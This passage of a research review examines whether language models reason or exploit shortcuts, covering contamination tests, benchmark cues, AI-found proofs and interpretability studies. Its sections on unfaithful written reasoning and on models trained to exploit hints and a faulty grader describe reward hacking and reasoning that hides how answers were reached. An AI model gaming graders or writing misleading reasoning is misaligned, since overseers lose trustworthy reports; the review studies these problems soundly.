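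| Model | Real riddles | Look-alikes | Riddles completed almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

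Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly adapted to the change and beat the human average on the look-alikes. Fascendini and colleagues estimate that it gave a trick answer to 3.4% of them, compared with 36% to 78% for the other models.

Remembering a riddle helped models solve it but made them less likely to solve its look-alike. When a model's continuation of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the real text, its odds of answering correctly were 1.43 times as high on the riddle and 0.76 times as high on the look-alike. That would lower a model's chance of solving a look-alike from 50% to 43%. Recall therefore seems to cause some of the errors, but the effect is modest. It also isn't inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorized the same number of riddles, but their scores on the look-alikes differed by more than 50 points.

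In 90.8% of the wrong answers to look-alikes, the model used a trick. If it said Friday was the horse's name, it was probably recalling the original answer. If it made up a new trick, it was treating the riddle's form as a cue, which is a shortcut. The researchers counted both as "inventive" answers, so their figures don't show how many errors came from each.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Each person saw three riddles and three look-alikes, so they could notice that some questions were literal, whereas the models received each item separately. A model might reasonably treat a look-alike as a misquoted riddle. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them detect the change.

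### Invented names in familiar passages

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, altered whole passages instead of single questions. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten altered versions of each introduction, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Hand-written rules kept each version consistent. For example, if a passage lists 14 casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the replacement numbers must also add up.

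All nine models did worse on the invented passages when the answer depended on the replaced details. On reasoning questions of this kind, the average loss was 6.5 to 8.1 points. The table gives the smallest and largest losses by type of question.

| Type of question | Smallest loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Dates and durations | 2.6 | 15.6 |
| Other inference | 7.4 | 15.7 |
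| Finding a stated fact | 1.9 | 9.3 |

Familiar content clearly helped with both reasoning questions and questions whose answers were stated in the passage. OLMo-3 7B Think lost 8.1 points on the first kind and 9.3 on the second. Unfamiliar names may make a text harder to read or an answer harder to reproduce. But they can't be the whole explanation, because only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers were unchanged by the replacements.

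Tighidet and colleagues then checked whether wrong answers repeated the real-world fact. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% did. They conclude that models rarely skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer. However, their edits may have removed the cues that trigger recall. For example, a question about an invented space program contains no name that would cue facts about Apollo. The low rate shows that models don't connect invented names to the real ones they replaced, but models may still recall answers when the names are real.

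Liu and colleagues changed only one number in each problem, which may be one reason the models they tested gave the old answer much more often. MemoReason reports a similar result for passages with only some details replaced. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose toward half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced too. Mixing real names with false facts may make the passage conflict with what the model has memorized.

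Longer reasoning did not remove the advantage of familiar text. GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.1 points higher on the real passages than on the invented ones at low effort, and 4.4 points higher at both medium and high effort. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 95.7% on the real passages and 92.3% on the invented ones. This 3.4-point drop is small, but it raised the error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%.

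### Cutting off the reasoning

A model may have memorized an answer that it can also work out, and when it reasons in full, it is hard to tell which it did. Lan and colleagues therefore prevented models from reasoning. With open models, they inserted the start of a final answer into the response, so the model had to complete it at once. With closed models, they asked for only the answer. They then compared accuracy on the original problems with accuracy on versions that had new wording and numbers.

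Some models can do short calculations without writing them down, but this ability should help equally with both versions. Higher accuracy on the originals therefore suggests memorized answers. The researchers first tested two models on training problems from GSM8K and MATH, which the models' developers had confirmed using. The control was GSM1K, a similar benchmark published after the models' training data ended. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning, in percent.

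| Model and benchmark | Original | Reworded | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (unseen) | 16.0 | – | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (unseen) | 23.3 | – | 22.2 |

The advantage appeared only on problems from the training data. It remained when those problems were reworded, so the models had linked the answers to the problems' content as well as their exact wording. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that success on reworded problems is evidence of reasoning.

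When Qwen2.5-Math could reason in full, it scored 95.8% on the original GSM8K problems and 96.2% on the renumbered ones. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning hides memorization. In their results, memorization also added nothing measurable to the model's normal score, perhaps because the model could already solve nearly every problem. Memorization can add more on harder benchmarks. When the researchers trained models on reworded versions of half of a difficult benchmark, accuracy rose on that half and stayed about the same on the other.

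They convert the p-value of each comparison into a "contamination confidence" C:

B = 1 / (−e · p ln p)

C = B / (1 + B).

Here p is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the model had not memorized the problems, and B is the greatest support the result could give to contamination. The formula applies when p is below about 0.37; above that, C is 0.5. A p-value of 0.05 gives a C of 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. These values are upper limits that assume contamination was as likely as not before the test.

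Without reasoning, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on MATH-500 (a set of 500 test problems from MATH) and 32.9% on the renumbered versions, which gives a C of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, with a C of 0.55. This lower C does not show that GPT-5.1 never saw the problems, and Lan and colleagues make no claim about its training data.

### Removing the cue from training data

Researchers who train a model themselves can alter the training examples as well as the test. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, did this with small networks trained from scratch on logic problems. Each problem contains facts, rules such as "if A and B, then C", and a statement, and the network has to decide whether the statement follows from the facts and rules.

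Randomly generated problems contain cues to whether the statement in question follows. It is more likely to follow when the problem mentions it more often (a correlation of 0.43), and the number of rules also predicts the answer (0.28). To weaken these cues, Vompa and Tammet copied problems and changed them slightly to reverse the answer. For example, they might delete a rule that the proof needs and add another that leads to the same conclusion but can't complete the proof. In the combined data, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.02.

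The researchers trained eight-layer networks on data with and without the near-copies, then tested them on problems from a different generator. Some networks learned only to give answers, while others also learned from written proofs. The table shows how many percentage points the near-copies added, with the researchers' margins of error.

| Training and type of answer | Proofs as long as in training | Longer proofs |
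|---|---|---|
| Trained with written proofs, answers directly | 7.1 ± 3.0 | 9.2 ± 2.3 |
| Trained on answers only, answers directly | −0.6 ± 7.8 | 2.2 ± 2.0 |
| Writes out a proof first | 3.7 ± 4.3 | 7.1 ± 7.0 |

Removing the cues improved direct answers most when the network had also trained on proofs. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network trained on answers alone may need the cues to make any progress and have too little to learn from without them. But on the hardest test, which had more statements and longer proofs, even the networks trained only on answers gained 7.8 points.

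In networks with up to 128 layers, direct answers became about as accurate as written proofs when the proofs were no longer than those in training. Longer proofs still required written steps. So direct answers can come from something closer to deduction than to counting, at least in small networks on artificial problems. The near-copies did not remove more complex patterns, so some cues may have remained.

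### Are gains in causal reasoning shortcuts?

CLADDER is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question comes with a description of what influences what and some probabilities. Because the program can produce new questions, a model can't simply recall the answers. But *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that the program repeats patterns that a model can learn.

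Comparing the first two probabilities alone answers many questions about the average effect of a treatment, for example. In another category, the answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect". A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy using features such as the question's length, certain phrases and the order of the probabilities.

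Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 examples, they all scored above 80%, and after 16,000, above 94%. The models improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned surface patterns.

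They then deleted the background and the description of causes from the questions. The answer cannot be determined without these, yet five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers deleted probabilities instead, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small deletions could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly in its original form, but almost never did when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

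This is good evidence that the benchmark can be solved without causal reasoning. As with the damaged inference items, it is weaker evidence about how the models answer intact questions. The random forest also can't account for all the results. On questions about what would have happened under rules with no element of chance, it scored 48.6%, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% with reasoning.

*Caliper* (2026) proposes that models rely on memorized associations between words. It reports that nine models did worse when the wording changed but the causal structure did not, and that the gap disappeared with made-up words. Word associations are a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5's accuracy. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on a version of CLADDER with nonsense words and 95.2% on one whose causal claims contradict common sense. Both versions keep the patterns in the question templates,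 which could still have helped the model.

On a second benchmark, CounterBench, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%, and every other commercial model was also close to chance. The fine-tuned models scored between 59% and 72%, and the random forest scored 79%. The fine-tuned models had learned something that carried over, but the surface features used by the random forest carried over even better. It is suspicious that models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 scored almost the same. They may all lack the ability, but they may also have favored one answer or read the questions differently than intended.

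The gains from fine-tuning could therefore come largely from shortcuts, but these experiments don't prove it. A challenge set built around these patterns would test this more directly.

### Unpublished calculations and new proofs

Altered problems still resemble ones that a model may have seen. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 well-defined calculations from unpublished research in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average.

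Models may have seen even unpublished problems, since a researcher might have discussed one with a chatbot. But the model found errors in some of the human solutions, and several of its answers that the researchers had first marked wrong turned out to be right. In those cases, a leaked solution would have led it to the wrong answer.

A model can't recall the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data, for most random inputs, with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found the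 proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

The proof was also verified in Lean, a proof-checking program. A system may use loose associations to decide what to try next, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. In the same month, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that it was verified in Lean too.

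A new proof can still draw on known methods, and their origin can be hard to trace. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's model could not have recalled a finished proof, because none existed yet, but the origin of its method is disputed. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model.

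These results can't come from recalling the answer, and a simple surface cue is an implausible explanation for them. A cue can favor "yes" over "no", or one of three labels, but it can't produce the result of a long calculation or a proof that Lean accepts. Proofs alone don't show how often a system succeeds, because failed attempts may go unreported. The physics test is more informative about the success rate because it has a fixed set of 50 problems.

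Success on such problems doesn't show what a model does when a cue is available. Cues offer little help in research calculations, but they often point to the right answer in familiar types of questions with few possible answers. Capable models can still follow cues, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it looked for tricks in literal questions. The riddle study did not include GPT-6 Astra, and we can't predict from GPT-6 Astra's physics score how it would have done.

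## Written reasoning and internal computation as evidence

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a model may have arrived at the answer first and then written steps that lead to it. Nwadike and colleagues call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another. Valid reasoning can be unfaithful, as when the model copied the answer from a hint, and faithful reasoning can contain mistakes.

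One suggested test of whether written reasoning is faithful is to change a step that should affect the answer and check whether the answer changes. In work by Lanham and colleagues, answers could stay the same even after the reasoning was paraphrased, cut short or given errors. Zaman and Srivastava point out that reasoning can leave a hint unmentioned and still be part of how the hint led to the answer. An unmentioned hint is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than an answer that stays the same when such a step is changed.

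### Removing the hint

An experimenter can also change the prompt. If a model answers correctly with a hint but incorrectly without it, the correct answer depended on the hint. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this test in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* to sort the responses of three small models into shortcuts and faithful reasoning. They set up three situations in which a shortcut was available.

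In the explicit-hint situation, a math problem began by stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which was always correct. In the implicit-hint situation, each problem's question number was its correct answer, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on such problems until it exploited the pattern. In the third situation, they trained the model with a faulty grader that accepted the right answer or any multiple of 5. Because this prompt contained no hint to remove, they regraded the same answers with a correct grader. They also built versions of all three situations for questions about code.

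A single pair of runs can mislead if the model's answers vary at random. Suppose a hint has no effect and the model solves a problem half the time. It will succeed with the hint and fail without it in 25% of pairs. The test can also miss shortcuts, because a model that could have solved the problem may copy the hint anyway. With the faulty grader, the test counts an ordinary mistake as a shortcut if the answer happens to be a multiple of 5.

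### Early commitment to an answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model using a shortcut settles on its answer early. To track this, they interrupted the reasoning after each step and inserted markers that made the model begin its final answer, much as Lan and colleagues cut off reasoning to detect contamination. They measured the model's confidence at that point as

C = Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the answer begins with token i. C is 0 if the model is certain and negative otherwise. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten digits, C is −2.30. If it gives one digit 0.97 and another 0.03, C is −0.13. The area under the curve of C over the course of the reasoning gives a single score, which is high if the model was confident early.

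The table shows how well this score separates shortcuts from faithful reasoning, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Math: explicit hint | Math: implicit hint | Math: faulty grader | Code: explicit hint | Code: implicit hint | Code: faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
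| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The score works well for mathematics, especially when the model learned the shortcut in training. It is much weaker for code, where answers are longer and their first token is less informative.

A model might also be confident early because a problem is easy, but this doesn't explain the results with hints. The shortcut problems are the ones the model failed without the hint, so they should be harder than the rest. The results with the faulty grader are more ambiguous, because a model trained with that grader could answer "5" to many problems, and this answer bias would also produce early confidence.

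Asking the models about their confidence worked poorly. When asked whether its answers to mathematics problems with explicit hints would pass, Qwen2.5-3B was usually less confident in its shortcut responses, and the score fell to 0.28. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model deliberately understating its confidence. A simpler explanation is that these problems were harder for the model, so its lower confidence was justified.

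The researchers also asked GPT-4o to spot shortcuts from the written reasoning. On mathematics, its F1 (which counts both missed shortcuts and false alarms) was between 0.59 and 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for early confidence. GPT-4o did poorly, since flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67 if half of them were shortcuts. The comparison somewhat favors early confidence, because they used labeled examples to choose its threshold.

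Reward models, which score responses during training, had a similar problem. Among the mathematics responses they accepted, the share with faithful reasoning was 9.4 percentage points lower than the share with correct answers. Faithfulness improved when the researchers attached a warning to responses with suspiciously early confidence.

Zhang and colleagues varied the hints and the grader but not the model's confidence, so they found only a correlation between early confidence and shortcut use. A model may also be confident early because it has worked out the answer internally.

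### Skipping a written step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic with one written step, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. A network can calculate the answer from the written step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two. To find out which it used, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number. The answer should change if the network used the written step and stay the same if it did not.

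With error-free training data, the networks used the written step. In another run, the researchers put errors into about 10% of the written steps but only 1% of the problems. The network first relied on the written step and was right about 90% of the time. Later it switched to the original problem and reached about 99% accuracy. In between, it became very uncertain whenever the two disagreed, which Wang and colleagues see as a basic form of self-checking. Longer training can make written reasoning less faithful if the steps in the training data are less reliable than the problems.

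The written step is also unnecessary for some problems. Another experiment used expressions of the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, modulo 38, and the researchers looked at cases where c was 0, 2 or 19. In (7 − 12) × c, for example, the difference is −5, or 33 modulo 38, so the written step is 33 × c.

- If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever number replaces 33.
- If c is 19, the product is 627, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 38. Every other odd number also gives 19, and every even number gives 0, so the network only needs to know whether a − b is odd or even.
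- If c is 2, the answer is 28. Only one other number, 14, gives the same result, so the network saves little by skipping the step.

Wang and colleagues found that changing the written number affected the answer less on these problems than on the full test set. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.) They conclude that the shortcut encourages networks to skip the step. But much of this difference could come from the arithmetic. A random replacement leaves the correct product unchanged with probability

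gcd(c, 38) / 38,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. This is 1 for c = 0, 0.5 for c = 19 and 0.05 for c = 2. If the three values are equally common, even a network that always used the written step would keep its answer on 52% of these problems, compared with 8% of the full set.

A fairer test would use only replacements that change the correct product, such as 34 instead of 33 when c is 19. When c is 0, the product is always 0, so those problems can't show whether a network used the step. Skipping the subtraction is also mathematically valid in that case.

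### Gradients of training examples

Written text is only one place to look for shortcuts. Researchers with access to a model can also examine its gradients, weights and activations.

A gradient describes how to change each weight to reduce the loss on an example. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose that examples which teach a shortcut have two signatures. Their gradients align poorly with the gradient on a validation set where the shortcut does not work, and more of the gradient comes from the final answer than from the reasoning before it. Let A be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) and R the answer's share of the gradient. With the researchers' settings, an example's shortcut score S and its weight w in training are

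S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

w = e^(−3S).

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.6, so it counts 17% as much as an example with a score of zero. The method also halves the part of a suspicious gradient that comes from the answer and removes the part that lies along the validation gradient. Removing this second part makes sense when the two gradients conflict, but it discards the part of the update that would help when A is between 0 and 0.3.

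Cao and colleagues tested the method on a network with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In one task, the network has to output whether a + b is at least 10, but in 70% of the training examples the shortcut "a is at least 5" gives the same answer. On test items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy over the three tasks was 19.4% with ordinary training, 54.6% with the best alternative method and 87.9% with the new method.

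Changing the examples' weights and gradients is an intervention, so the improvement is good evidence that the whole procedure works on these tasks. The link between the score and shortcuts is only a correlation (r = 0.67). As a detector, the score did slightly worse than picking the examples on which the model was most confident (F1 of 0.64 versus 0.69). The method also needs validation data free of the shortcut, and a natural further comparison would be to add those 500 examples to ordinary training.

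### Removing part of a fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, intervene on the weights after training. For each weight matrix, they calculate how fine-tuning changed it and split the change into components ordered by size:

W_tuned − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ **u**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

They then delete the smaller components, which they call the tail, and add the rest back to the original weights. This requires no further training.

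They tried this on three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on four tasks, including MNLI. They measured the gap in accuracy between items where the shortcut helps and items where it hurts. Keeping only 5% to 20% of the components reduced the gap by 23% to 68%, at a cost of less than two points of accuracy. (The abstract speaks of a fivefold reduction, but 68% is about threefold.)

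The order in which components are deleted matters. On online comments, deleting the large components instead of the small ones lowered accuracy faster than it reduced the gap, and deleting components at random had an intermediate effect. But every deletion also moves the model back toward its state before fine-tuning, and Sun and Troitskii can't say how much of the improvement comes from this. They also chose how much to delete by measuring the gap, which requires already knowing the shortcut.

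In a control experiment, every negative film review in the training data contained an added marker. The fine-tuned model followed the marker and scored about 51% on a balanced test, compared with 88% before fine-tuning. Deleting components raised the score to 87%, but only by undoing most of what the model had learned, so the marker's influence was not confined to the tail. GRASP, the method that prevented emergent misalignment, is based on the assumption that an unwanted persona is the strongest direction in an update. A shortcut's location in the weights may depend on how consistently it appears in the training data.

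### Word overlap in a model's representations

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for the influence of shared words in models' activations. In each layer, they checked whether a sentence's representation was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a distractor, which shared many of the sentence's words but had a different meaning.

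Shared words caused errors at every depth in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, though less often in later layers. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network. Models trained to compare meanings separated sentences about different things almost perfectly but often failed when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as who did what to whom.

The researchers also trained linear probes to identify individual words from the activations. The probes did worst in the middle layers, where shared words also caused the most errors. Word overlap can therefore affect a representation even where individual words are hard to read from it.

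These comparisons are correlational, and information about overlap can be present in a representation without affecting the model's answer. This information is also not always harmful, since RoBERTa's accuracy fell when Joshi and colleagues erased it.

Rizwan and colleagues then edited a model's weights to change one fact and measured the effect on unrelated questions. The most likely answer changed for 56.6% of the questions worded like the edited fact and 49.3% of those worded differently. Similar wording made the edit spread further, but most of the damage didn't depend on similar wording. The experiment didn't vary the similarity between representations, so it doesn't prove that this similarity caused the extra damage.

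### A bag of arithmetic heuristics

Circuit studies try to find the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four pre-trained models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

Researchers recorded a model's activations on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied them, one component at a time, into the model's run on another prompt, whose answer was 158. A component matters if the copy makes 158 less likely or 38, the answer to the first prompt, more likely. In the later half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough to produce most of the model's correct answers.

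Many of these neurons follow narrow rules. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes those results more likely. Others respond to even numbers, certain digit patterns or two equal operands. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules, although they chose the categories themselves and required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that most activated a neuron and those that fit the rule.

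Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, with a larger effect on prompts that fit the rule than on other prompts. This is causal evidence that the rules contribute to the answers. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

Prompts the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of heuristics. However, the neurons matched by the prompts it got wrong gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

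### Can narrow rules amount to reasoning?

Many narrow rules can combine into an exact method. The remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 uniquely identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000. They are 2, 6 and 5 for 226, and 5, 2 and 3 for 68. Subtracting the second set from the first, and adding the divisor when a result is negative, gives 4, 4 and 2. The only number in the range with these remainders is 158, which equals 226 − 68.

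A table for this method needs 49 + 121 + 169 = 339 entries, while there are about 500,000 subtractions with numbers and results in this range. No single entry contains the answer, but together the entries solve all of those subtractions, including any that a model has never seen. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to remainders, but they did not find this exact scheme, and the rules they did find are less reliable. Still, the example shows that a method made of narrow rules isn't necessarily a shortcut.

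Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to an algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that can capture both a number's size and its position in a repeating cycle. The models appear to add two numbers by combining their positions, much as people add hours on a clock, and interventions on the models support this account. The account may be compatible with the bag of heuristics, since a neuron that responds to a remainder could be one part of this clock-like calculation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists evidence for both views, including separate groups of neurons for the digits in each decimal place.

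A model can also take several steps without writing any of them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes how Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first identified Texas internally and then Austin. An answer without written steps is therefore not necessarily a shortcut. Nwadike and colleagues, however, define reasoning as a process that can take as many steps as a problem requires, and a single pass through a network has a fixed depth. They would not count a fixed arithmetic circuit as reasoning, even if it always gave the right answer.

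Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use a shared set of neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. Switching these neurons off greatly reduced the models' ability to produce correct answers, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Yet performance still varied by format, with Llama 3 8B solving 97% of multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

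Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the 8B model had solved when they were written as code or as word problems, but not when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, so they conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. However, some of the copied activations come from layers where a linear probe can already decode the answer, so the copying may have transferred the answer instead of repairing the calculation.

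Other arithmetic rules are more clearly shortcuts. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examines models that write a sum from left to right and so must predict each carry before working out the digits that cause it. The models look only one digit ahead. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the rule predicts no carry into the hundreds and gives 302. But 7 + 5 carries 1 into the tens, which raises the 9 to 10 and carries 1 into the hundreds, so the correct answer is 402. In random three-digit sums, the middle digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases and the last digits produce a carry in 45%, so the rule gets the hundreds wrong only 4.5% of the time. A model that relied on it could score above 95% on random sums and still fail every item in a challenge set made up of sums like 147 + 255.
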